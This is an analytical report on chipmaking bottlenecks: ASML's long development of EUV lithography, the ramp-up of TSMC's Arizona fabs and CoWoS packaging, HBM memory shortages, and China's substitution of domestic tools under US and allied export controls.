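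Increasing the power of an EUV light source doesn't raise output in full proportion, because the stage holding the wafer still needs time to move between exposure fields. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026) reports that ASML plans to raise power from 600 to 1,000 watts by 2030, a 67% increase, and expects output to rise from 220 to 330 wafers per hour, a 50% increase.

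The tin also limits how long the machine can run. Fast tin particles damage and coat the collector, so hydrogen flows through the vessel to slow them down and carry tin away as a gas. Fomenkov and colleagues reported collectors that had lasted more than 100 billion pulses, which is about 23 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. The industry's early target for critical parts was 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years.

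### Five years for immersion, 22 for EUV

| Step | Immersion DUV (ASML) | EUV (ASML) |
|---|---|---|
| First research on the idea | 1980s | 1980s |
| Start of ASML's development | December 2001 | 1997 |
| First prototype | 2003 | 2006 |
| First machine at a chipmaker | 2004 (TSMC) | 2010 (Samsung) |
| First machine for volume production | 2006 | 2013 |
| First mass production | about 2006–07 | 2019 |

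Immersion lithography developed quickly partly because another plan had failed. The industry had intended to move to 157-nanometre light, but the calcium fluoride lenses needed for this split the light in a way that no design could tolerate. At a conference on that problem in December 2001, engineers began discussing putting water under a 193-nanometre lens instead. ASML had a prototype producing images by autumn 2003. Sixteen chipmakers tested it in the first half of 2004, according to Semiconductor Digest. In February 2006, TSMC (2006) reported test wafers with as few as three defects each.

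The five years cover only the step from dry to immersion lithography. ASML had already sold its first 193-nanometre scanner in 1998, and Zeiss could adapt an existing lens. A company without a dry scanner would have to develop one first.

The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1986, to an audience that hardly believed them. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) follows the technology from there through American government laboratories. When the US Department of Energy stopped funding the work, Intel led the founding of a consortium, EUV LLC, in 1997. Its members committed $250 million to three national laboratories, where more than 100 researchers worked on EUV. The programme was planned for three years but ran for six, and it produced a prototype machine. ASML joined in 1999,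 after promising to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55% of its components there.

In 1997 an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidate lithography methods, behind those that used X-rays, electrons and ions. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, researchers began with six possible light sources for EUV and ranked the eventual winner, a tin plasma made by lasers, last.

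### The missed power targets

Zeiss solved much of the mirror problem fairly early, and by 2009 the light source was the main obstacle. Laser Focus World's *Cymer and ASML ship first EUV source that could extend Moore's law* (2009) reported that Cymer, then an independent company in San Diego, shipped its first source to ASML that July and announced 75 watts. But in 2011 the sources at customers delivered at most 10 watts of steady, controlled light. According to *ASML redefines EUV productivity roadmap* (2011), machines could then expose 15 to 20 wafers an hour. ASML promised 60 an hour by the middle of 2012 and admitted that the industry had invested too little in the source.

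It missed that date too. Cymer reported 40 to 55 watts in early 2013. ASML's engineers reached 210 watts for an hour around the beginning of 2016. In July 2017, ASML announced that it had reached the 250 watts chipmakers wanted.

Engineers made EUV light sources brighter by changing how the laser hits the tin. In the 2011 sources, the droplet itself triggered the laser, which was simple but gave engineers no control over the shape of the pulse. About 8 kilowatts reached the droplets, and 0.8% of it became EUV light. By 2013, with a separately timed laser and a pre-pulse, the figures were 12 kilowatts and 2.5%. Together, the two gains give almost five times as much light, which matches the rise in usable power from 10 to 50 watts. Later lasers raised the efficiency above 5%.

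In 2012, at ASML's request, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to its research over five years. ASML (2012) said the money was for next-generation lithography in general. The three customers also bought 23% of the company for €3.85 billion, but ASML passed that cash on to its other shareholders, so only about a quarter of the combined €5.23 billion went to development. In October 2012 ASML agreed to buy Cymer for $2.5 billion, and completed the purchase in 2013.

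The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. In *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's technology chief Jos Benschop recalls predicting volume production for 2006 and calls the result "13 years late".

### Why Nikon and Canon gave up

Nikon and Canon together held 70 to 75% of the world lithography market until about 1995, but by 2002 ASML alone had more than half. Chuma attributes the change to the growing complexity of the machines, whose software had reached more than ten million lines. A small group of engineers could no longer understand a whole scanner, and Chuma argues that ASML was better at dividing it into modules that its own staff and outside specialists could work on together. Some Japanese specialists instead blamed the decline of Japan's chipmakers, who had been Nikon and Canon's natural customers. Either way, ASML took the lead before EUV became a product, so it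 had more sales to pay for EUV development.

The two companies still had money, patents and interested buyers. In 2003 Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to draw Nikon into EUV. In 2004 ASML and Zeiss paid Nikon about $145 million to settle a patent dispute. Nikon also built a working EUV machine, which printed 22-nanometre lines in Intel's tests. Nikon reported that the resist, not the optics, limited the result.

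Canon stopped developing EUV machines in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. VerWey points to the rising cost of the machines, which ASML and Nikon had quoted at $15 million to $20 million each in 2001. By 2010, ASML's first pre-production model cost $120 million. In 2013 Nikon argued in *Immersion Extension and the Transition to 450 mm Highlighted at LithoVision* that EUV would struggle to compete on cost even against multi-patterning unless sources became much stronger and resists more sensitive. This was a reasonable judgement at the time, since the best sources produced only about 50 watts.

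Nikon focused on better immersion machines and on equipment for 450-millimetre wafers, which chipmakers never adopted. It also thought that EUV optics with a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.32 to 0.35 would serve only one generation of chips, and wanted an NA above 0.4. ASML shipped machines with an NA of 0.33, which are still the main machines used in advanced chipmaking, and shipped its first 0.55 NA machine in 2023.

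Both Japanese companies had also spent years on rival technologies. Canon worked on X-ray lithography until 2001 and Nikon on electron beams until 2005.

The US government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese lithography companies, and the consortium's former head later said that this had prevented real competition. But Japan had its own publicly funded EUV programme, and Nikon's machine performed well without the licence, so the restriction probably slowed the Japanese companies more than it stopped them. They were free to sell EUV machines, and customers would have welcomed a second supplier, but they left because they could not see how the machines would pay for themselves.

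### What took the time, and what a later entrant can skip

A newcomer can save the most time on the physics that ASML had to work out. It already knows that tin works, that a pre-pulse helps and that 13.5 nanometres is the right wavelength, and ASML's engineers have published much of the principle. It can also skip liquid xenon, which ASML worked on early as the plasma fuel and which AI Futures Project and The Substrate's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes was a dead end. A newcomer would still have to find the exact droplet shapes, pulse timings and gas flows, which took ASML's engineers years even after they had the right idea.

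ASML's suppliers are harder to bypass. ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself and depends on some 5,000 suppliers. Several had to develop new products, such as the laser amplifier that the German company TRUMPF built for the light source. Before they could make the newest mirrors, Zeiss and ASML had to invent instruments precise enough to measure them. Zeiss's EUV optics subsidiary works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it, and ASML also owns the company that makes the light source. Even a rival free of export controls would therefore need its own optics and light source.

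Much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who have worked on the machines for decades. A newcomer can hire some of them, as China's EUV project has done with former ASML employees. This shortens the search for solutions, but only for the subsystems those people know.

A newcomer can hardly skip the learning that happens in customers' fabs. ASML placed five early machines with chipmakers, who used them for years to develop masks, resists and chip designs while the light source was still too weak for production. Products appeared two years after the source reached 250 watts. Benschop says chipmakers needed one or two generations of chips to master the technology. A newcomer benefits from the resists and mask tools that now exist, if it can buy them, but it still needs a capable fab willing to run wafers on a machine that is worse than ASML's.

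These causes overlapped, so the years of delay from each can't be added up. Some of the delay came from a lack of urgency. Immersion and multi-patterning worked so well that chipmakers could wait for EUV, and a 32% fall in chip sales in 2001 cut research budgets. A country that cannot buy the machines has a stronger reason to hurry, and can accept poor ones. ASML's EUV machines exposed 20 wafers an hour in 2011, and a fab would need more than six of them to match one that exposes 125. A government might pay for the extra machines, though a chipmaker able to buy the faster one would not.

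Newcomers have overtaken a leader quickly before. The American company GCA introduced the first wafer stepper, a machine that exposes a wafer field by field, in 1976. Nikon sold its first stepper four years later and led the world market by 1990. It made its own lenses, and the machines were far simpler than today's. Nikon now wants to win back customers in immersion lithography, a technology it has sold for well over a decade, and TrendForce reports that it plans to deliver a prototype of a new scanner in its 2028 financial year. The scanner will accept masks made for ASML's machines to make switching easier for chipmakers.

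## How fast factories, packaging and memory have grown since 2020

ASML needed 22 years for EUV because nobody had built such a machine before. Making more of something that already exists should take much less time, and the AI boom has tested how much less. Since 2023 buyers of AI chips have had plenty of money, the United States has subsidised new factories, and chipmakers outside China have been largely free to buy any tool on the market. Yet TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm wafers and its CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply in September 2026, as Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported. (Names like 3 nm stand for generations of manufacturing process, and a smaller number means a newer one.)

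### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started building in April 2021. It planned to reach full production in 2024 but pushed the date back to 2025 because of labour problems on the site, according to Fortune (2024). The fab began volume production on a 4 nm process in the fourth quarter of 2024, four and a half years after the announcement.

TSMC said the yield at its Arizona fab was comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan, and Fortune reported that early yields had been even better. TSMC was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan and had sent experienced engineers to Phoenix, so the result is weak evidence of how a company new to the process would do. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips* reports that the chips cost more than the same chips from Taiwan, though customers were willing to pay.

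TSMC's second Arizona fab has taken longer. The company first aimed to start production in 2026, then in 2027 or 2028. Workers raised the last steel beam in February 2024 (GPEC, *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab*, 2024), but the production tools were not due to start arriving until the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). In January 2026 TSMC brought the start of production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers urged it to hurry, Focus Taiwan reported. By October it was aiming for the third quarter of 2027.

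The building went about two and a half years without production tools, and TSMC expects to reach volume production less than a year after they arrive. Having an empty fab shell ready therefore takes years off the time needed to increase production when demand suddenly rises.

Governments and customers kept increasing their funding. In April 2024 the US government offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion, and TSMC added a third Arizona fab, raising its planned investment there to more than $65 billion, according to GPEC (2024). The plan grew to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026. It now covers ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but has not announced a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground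 on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

TSMC's Arizona fabs are producing chips, but far fewer than its fabs in Taiwan. Apple's Tim Cook expects more than 100 million Apple chips from Arizona in 2026. When TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022, it expected the two fabs together to make over 600,000 wafers a year. TSMC shipped about 15 million wafers in 2025, so the two fabs would add about 4% to that, some eight years after the first announcement. Their share of the most advanced wafers would be higher, since many of TSMC's wafers use older processes.

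TSMC also still has to fly its Arizona wafers to Taiwan, where it does all its advanced packaging, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. It aims to have CoWoS packaging running in Arizona by 2029, and the packaging company Amkor plans to open a plant there in early 2028, according to UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. Until then, an interruption of packaging in Taiwan would stop production of most accelerators made from Phoenix wafers.

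### Building times compared

| Fab | Process | Construction began | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (Fab 18, first phase) | 5 nm | January 2018 | spring 2020 | just over 2 years |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | 2022 | end of 2025 | 3 years or a little more |
| Kumamoto, Japan (first fab) | 12 to 28 nm | April 2022 | end of 2024 | about 2¾ years |
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | April 2021 | end of 2024 | about 3½ years |
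| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | by December 2022 | third quarter of 2027 (plan) | over 4½ years |

These build times aren't fully comparable. The Japanese fab makes much older kinds of chip, the Taiwanese 2 nm fabs had to wait for a new process to be ready, and TSMC left the second Arizona building unused until there was customer demand. But the first Arizona fab used a process that already worked and took well over a year longer than the 5 nm plant in Tainan.

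TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that building a fab normally takes two to three years and ramping it up takes another one to two. In July, he said that developing a new process, building the fab and ramping it up now take five to seven years in total.

TSMC can build faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, although TSMC may have begun preparing earlier. The fab joins an existing cluster, so engineers and suppliers are already nearby.

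Elon Musk has set a similar pace for Terafab, a chip project he is developing with Tesla and SpaceX. He plans a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), though he admits that the dates are very uncertain. If Terafab meets them, it will have gone from announcement to volume production in about two and a half years, faster than either of TSMC's first two Arizona fabs. That would suggest that much of the usual delay is avoidable.

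While it builds new fabs, TSMC is increasing output from its existing ones by converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, making its production lines more productive, and sharing capacity between fabs for neighbouring generations. These measures take effect sooner than a new fab but can add only a little output. TSMC's fabs were already running at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), so running them at full capacity would have added only 3.5% to output. Converting tools also reduces 5 nm capacity, which other customers want.

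### CoWoS doubled every year

In the CoWoS process, TSMC places processors and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet with very fine wiring. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate. TSMC does not publish its capacity, so the figures below are estimates by analysts and the trade press. They are given in interposer wafers per month.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth in the year |
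|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 15,000 | |
| 2024 | about 35,000 | 130% |
| 2025 | about 75,000 | 115% |
| 2026 | 115,000 to 140,000 | 50 to 90% |
| 2027 (forecasts) | 170,000 to 227,000 | |

The 2026 range comes from MForum.ru's *CoWoS остается основой для крупнейших ИИ-чипов, и CoPoS все ближе* (2026). By TecnoAndroid's figure of 130,000 for the end of 2026, capacity grew almost ninefold in three years, roughly doubling each year. That is far faster than any fab expansion. Packaging equipment is simpler than lithography equipment, and TSMC could install it in buildings it already had or could finish quickly.

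Still, the shortage persisted despite this growth. In September 2023, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' CoWoS needs and expected the shortage to ease within a year and a half. The shortfall was only about 4,000 wafers a month, and TSMC added five times that in 2024 alone, but orders rose faster. In July 2026, Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth.

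Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS output for 2027 have risen too, from about 170,000 wafers a month in April 2026. By July, market talk had risen to at least 200,000, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). In the autumn, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave a target of 227,000. TecnoAndroid's report is more cautious, forecasting 260,000 only at the end of 2028. Packaging tools now take seven to nine months to deliver, up from three to six. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said the company's expected equipment needs for the expansion had reached 1.9 times the original estimate by July.

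Packages are also getting bigger, so fewer fit on each wafer. Chipmakers measure them in reticles, where one reticle is a full exposure field of 26 by 33 millimetres. TSMC makes interposers of 5.5 reticles today and plans 14 reticles for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). If the interposers are square, about nine of the 5.5-reticle size fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer, but only three of the 14-reticle size, because a two-by-two block of those would be 310 millimetres from corner to corner. If capacity doubled by the end of 2028 and every customer moved to the largest size, TSMC would make a third fewer packages than before. Each would hold about two and a half times as much silicon, so the total area of packaged silicon would rise by 70% rather than doubling.

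TSMC is working to replace the round wafer with a large rectangular panel, which wastes less area at the edges. It has built a pilot line, and MForum.ru expects mass production in 2028 or 2029.

### Intel and other packagers

Other companies have taken over some of the packaging work. Intel's main alternative, EMIB-T, replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges, embedded in the substrate only where two chips have to exchange data. MForum.ru cites estimates that it costs a few hundred dollars per chip, against $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate that Intel's capacity would be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. That is 7 to 9% of TSMC's planned capacity in 2027 and 15 to 17% in 2028.

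Amkor, ASE and UMC have also taken orders that TSMC had no capacity for. The chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries agreed in 2026 to make interposers for CoWoS in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract, and expects to ramp up production in the first half of 2028. Even a company with working fabs needs well over a year to add a part that is fairly simple by chipmaking standards.

Wei says he welcomes the competition. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, and a customer who can't get a processor packaged won't buy the wafer. TSMC therefore has a reason to help its packaging rivals, which a dominant supplier usually lacks, so this chokepoint may ease sooner than others.

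### Why high-bandwidth memory is hard to expand

To make HBM, manufacturers thin ordinary memory (DRAM) chips until they are finer than a hair, run thousands of vertical connections through them, and stack 8 to 12 of them on a base chip. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, a 12-layer stack works 89% of the time (0.99¹²). At 95% per layer, it works 54% of the time.

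HBM also takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, the standard memory in servers and PCs, according to Micron. A wafer of HBM therefore holds about a third as many bits. If memory makers move 20% of their wafers to HBM, total output falls from 100 bits to about 87 (80 + 20/3), and the whole loss falls on buyers of phones and PCs.

Qualification takes a long time even for experienced firms. Samsung presented its 12-layer HBM3E stack in February 2024, but the stack reportedly didn't pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025. The delay left SK hynix with most of Nvidia's orders. Chinese makers face a different problem because they can't buy all the tools.

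Memory makers had few spare buildings when AI demand jumped in 2025 because they had cut investment after prices collapsed in 2023, as rare earth miners did when their prices fell after 2011. In October 2025 SK hynix said it had already found buyers for its entire 2026 output. Two months later Micron told investors it could supply only half to two thirds of what several key customers wanted.

Memory prices rose sharply. In February 2026 TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 90 to 95% in one quarter. HBM prices moved less because long contracts fix them further ahead. In July Wei said he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86%. A company with that margin sells its products for about seven times what they cost to make, compared with about three times at TSMC. Wei also reported weaker demand for cheaper phones and PCs, whose makers could not absorb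 the higher memory prices. Loudspeaker makers had been in a similar position during the rare earth shortage.

### When the new memory plants open

Micron broke ground on a memory fab in Idaho in September 2022. As of December 2025, it expected the fab's first wafers in mid-2027, almost five years after breaking ground. It expected its planned site in New York to start supplying memory in 2030. SK hynix moved up the opening of its first fab in Yongin, South Korea, by three months, to February 2027. Early in 2026, Micron agreed to buy an existing fab building from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC, but did not expect meaningful output there until the second half of 2027.

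Sales of DRAM-making equipment will also rise, by 39% in 2026, 27% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). That would bring them to about twice their 2025 level. Output will grow more slowly than spending, because part of the money only replaces older processes and equipment makers have raised their prices, as Wei complained of the tools TSMC buys.

### Testers and glass cloth

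As packaging capacity grew, the shortage moved to testing. Nvidia's Blackwell processors reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, Hopper, and the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long as Hopper. Machines that could test 100,000 Hoppers a month could test about 29,000 Blackwells, or perhaps 14,000 Rubins. Wei said in July that testers were scarce and that TSMC had to spend more on them. SEMI reports that sales of test equipment grew 55% in 2025. It expects them to grow 31% in 2026, to $15.3 billion, while sales of packaging equipment grow by less than 10%.

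Another example is the glass cloth that is soaked in resin to make the core of a chip substrate. When a large AI package heats up, the substrate has to expand about as little as the silicon on top of it, or the package warps and its connections crack. Most of the best substrates use T-glass, which expands about half as much with heat as ordinary glass. Nearly all T-glass comes from one Japanese company, Nitto Boseki (Nittobo).

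In 2025 Nittobo could not make enough glass cloth to meet demand. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, which had recovered quickly after the 2011 earthquake, warned customers that its substrate materials would be late. Its own plants were fine this time, but it could not get enough of the glass. Phone makers then had to compete with AI companies for the same cloth, and Apple reportedly sent staff to Japan to secure supplies. Other producers in Taiwan and China make similar glass, but substrate makers have to qualify it before they can use it. Nittobo is building new capacity in Fukushima, and in early 2026 the industry did not expect the shortage to ease much before the second half of 2027.

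A higher price for the cloth would hardly affect demand for accelerators, but Nittobo still has reason to expand cautiously, because it needs costly furnaces to melt the glass and they would stand idle if the AI boom ended. Dow had a similar concern about restarting its resin plant in 1993.

### Designing around scarce memory

Chip designers can also use less of whatever is in short supply. The start-ups Groq and Cerebras built processors that keep a model's data in on-chip memory (SRAM) instead of HBM, which also lets them generate answers very quickly. Groq's first chip, made on an old 14 nm process, did not need CoWoS either. In December 2025 Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its leaders.

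Their weakness is memory capacity. Groq's first chip held 0.23 gigabytes. An AI model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs more than 300 of these chips. The same model fits on a single Nvidia B200, which has 192 gigabytes of HBM.

Newer processes help little, because an SRAM cell takes up about 0.021 square micrometres at both 5 nm and 3 nm. Replacing the B200's HBM would take 1.5 trillion of these cells, or roughly 32,000 square millimetres of silicon, which is almost half a wafer before adding any wiring or arithmetic units. That would shift demand from memory makers to TSMC's advanced fabs, which also have almost no spare capacity. On-chip memory therefore makes most sense where speed is worth a high price, and it can probably replace only a small share of HBM.

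Software can save memory too. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the space it needs, usually with a small loss of accuracy. But the designers of the largest chips are adding more memory. TSMC expects its biggest packages to carry up to 24 HBM stacks by 2029, twice as many as today.

### Ramp rates compared with demand

| Response | Time lag | Observed or planned growth |
|---|---|---|
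| TSMC adds CoWoS lines | 7–9 months for tools, longer if it needs a building | about 100% a year, 2023–26 |
| TSMC adds 3 nm and 5 nm wafers | 15–20 months at an existing site | about 25% a year, 2022–27 |
| TSMC adds 2 nm wafers | over 5 years, including development | more than 100% in 2027 |
| TSMC builds abroad | 2¾ to 4¾ years | about 4% of its 2025 output after 8 years (Arizona) |
| Intel adds EMIB-T packaging | already running on a small scale | more than 100% in 2028 |
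| Memory makers expand | 1½ years in an existing building, up to 5 in a new one | equipment sales up 39% in 2026; output growth lower |

Demand has grown at a similar pace. In January 2026 TSMC expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high 50s each year for five years. In July Wei said the outlook was stronger than that but gave no number. TSMC's total sales, including phone chips, should rise 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Some revenue growth comes from price increases, so the number of wafers is growing somewhat more slowly.

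The July call allows a rough estimate of how long the wafer shortage will last. An analyst said that colleagues assumed demand for 3 nm and newer chips was 30 to 50% above supply and expected the gap to close in three or four years. Take 40%, let demand grow 55% a year, and let supply grow 70% a year, which TSMC planned for the 2 nm family from 2026 to 2028:

time to close the gap = ln(1.40) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.55) ≈ 3.6 years

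If demand grows 65% a year, supply growing 70% a year would take 11 years to catch up, and the gap would keep widening if supply grew only 25%. The 70% is a generous estimate of supply growth because it covers only TSMC's newest process. The calculation probably overstates demand growth too, since demand includes phones and PCs as well as AI. Wei gave no figure for the gap, calling it only "very big". Small changes in either growth rate greatly change the result, so nobody can forecast the end of this shortage with much confidence.

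All of these rates come from companies expanding what they already do well. If TSMC's packaging were lost, growth would start from other companies' much smaller capacity. The analysts expect Intel to reach 42,500 wafers a month at the end of 2028. From there, Intel would need another year and a half to reach the 130,000 that TSMC had at the end of 2026 if it doubled its capacity every year, as TSMC did, or three and a half years if it kept adding about 25,000 wafers a month of capacity each year. Amkor and ASE would shorten this, and so would the packaging tools that TSMC could no longer use. But customers would have to redesign and requalify their chips for another process before the new capacity helped them.

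## China's replacement of foreign chipmaking tools, 2018 to 2026

Unlike TSMC and Micron, which could buy any tool on the market as they expanded, Chinese chipmakers have been losing access to foreign tools in stages since 2018. Their response is the best evidence so far of how fast a country can replace chipmaking machines it can no longer buy abroad. Chinese companies now supply more than 40% of the etching and deposition tools that Chinese fabs buy. Their first immersion lithography machines for chip production are due to reach customers in 2026, and they have no EUV machine that can print a chip.

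### The controls on tools

The first control stopped ASML from selling one EUV machine to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. ASML had a Dutch licence for the sale, but from 2018 the US government pressed the Netherlands to block such sales, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, and in 2019 the Dutch government let the licence lapse. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since.

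The United States also put Chinese companies on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to them. It added Huawei in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and YMTC, a maker of flash memory, in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales of American tools to any Chinese fab making advanced chips. The rules also stopped Americans from working in those fabs without a licence, so Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA withdrew their engineers. Japan and the Netherlands adopted narrower rules in 2023.

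| In force | Rule | Tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dutch refusal to renew ASML's licence | EUV machines |
| October 2022 | US rules for advanced fabs | American tools, parts and service |
| July 2023 | Japanese licence rules | 23 kinds of equipment, including some for deposition, cleaning and lithography |
| September 2023 | Dutch licence rules | ASML's newer immersion machines (NXT:2000i and later) |
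| September 2024 | wider Dutch rules | older immersion machines (NXT:1970i and 1980i) |
| December 2024 | wider US rules | more tool types, and about 140 more companies on the Entity List |

Chinese fabs used the gaps between these dates to stock up. They imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project and The Substrate, and some fabs can still buy the NXT:1980Di under licence. China's share of ASML's system sales was 41% in 2024, 33% in 2025 and about 20% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

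### The MATCH Act and the servicing of old machines

American companies may not service tools in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may service theirs, including models they can no longer sell there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap in the controls. Both companies keep full-time staff at the fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts.

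The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in the US House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, aims to bring allied export controls into line with American ones. The original text gave officials 150 days to persuade allied governments to match American controls. If any refused, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, on the ground that the machines contain American technology or parts. The text covered every immersion DUV machine regardless of performance. It also required a licence for all servicing at advanced Chinese fabs, with a policy of refusing applications, and defined servicing to include remote software updates and staff training.

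The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. An amendment had removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools. In July, lawmakers moved to put the bill into the annual defence authorisation act, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent they needed, gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

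As of 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act is not law, but it probably will be soon. It is attached to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century and expects to put to a final vote before the holidays. The White House has signalled support for some of the attached measures, including tighter controls on Dutch and Japanese tools, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act extremely careless and unnecessary, according to UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США*.

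The servicing clause has been weakened, so companies would need US permission to service restricted tools but would no longer be banned outright from doing so. The practical effect depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants. If the president signed the act at the end of December and the original deadlines survived, American controls on the allies' tools could begin around the end of May 2027. The original text allowed one 90-day extension, to late August, and acknowledged that China might use the extra time to stockpile equipment.

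Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think that China's most advanced tools would all stop working within a year if foreign suppliers stopped servicing them. ChinaTalk doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and those engineers could go on repairing the same machines for a new employer. Spare parts are the harder problem. A DUV machine regularly needs its laser replaced, for example, and the usual suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply the lasers instead.

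China's experience since 2022 suggests that fabs' output would decline slowly if they lost foreign support. Its advanced fabs kept running after the American engineers left, and they already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to maintain and upgrade older ASML machines. But they still had Dutch and Japanese help with their other tools, so we can't tell from this how they would manage with no foreign help.

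### Etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection

Chinese toolmakers have gained market share quickly outside lithography. According to China's semiconductor industry association, cited by Tom's Hardware, domestic tools made up 35% of Chinese fabs' tool purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier and above the government's 30% target.

| Type of tool | Domestic share, 2025 | Chinese suppliers |
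|---|---|---|
| Etching | over 40% | AMEC, Naura |
| Thin-film deposition | over 40% | Naura, Piotech |
| Cleaning | no comparable figure | ACM Research, Naura |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% | Skyverse |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for packaging and older chips | SMEE |
| All tools | 35% | |

The overall domestic share rose by about 8 percentage points a year. Buyers of rare earths moved at a similar pace after 2010, replacing 10% of the market each year with other materials, although a fab has to do far more testing before it accepts a new machine. If the domestic share stayed at its 2025 level, Chinese fabs would still buy about $29 billion of foreign tools in 2026, out of the $44.3 billion that Goldman Sachs expects them to spend.

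Naura sells the widest range of tools and grew the most. It took in 27.1 billion yuan ($4 billion) in the first three quarters of 2025. At that rate, its annual revenue would be six times what it was in 2020. It became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales, ahead of KLA. ACM Research, which does most of its business in China, sold $901 million of equipment in 2025, mainly cleaning tools, and expects sales of up to $1.18 billion in 2026.

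American suppliers provided roughly half of YMTC's fab equipment before the US restrictions of 2022. By 2026 the company was moving towards fabs equipped mostly with Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

The American controls helped Chinese toolmakers find customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the controls gave Chinese fabs a stronger incentive to buy domestic tools and help develop them. Government money also helped, as did a rule that from the end of 2025 at least half of the equipment for new fab capacity must be Chinese. The effects of these measures are hard to separate because they overlapped.

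The shares probably overstate how independent of foreign tools the fabs have become. They cover purchases for all fabs, including those that make simple chips on older processes, where a less precise tool is good enough. A tool built in China can also contain foreign parts. In March 2026 the heads of YMTC and Naura, along with a co-founder of SMIC, jointly called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

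### Why lithography fell behind

Chinese firms were already selling etching and deposition tools when the export controls arrived. AMEC was founded in 2004 by someone who had worked for years at Lam Research and Applied Materials. Several American and Japanese companies competed in these markets, so newcomers could hire experienced people and buy parts from a range of suppliers. In lithography, newcomers could not buy from the best suppliers, because ASML's contracts bar its main suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else.

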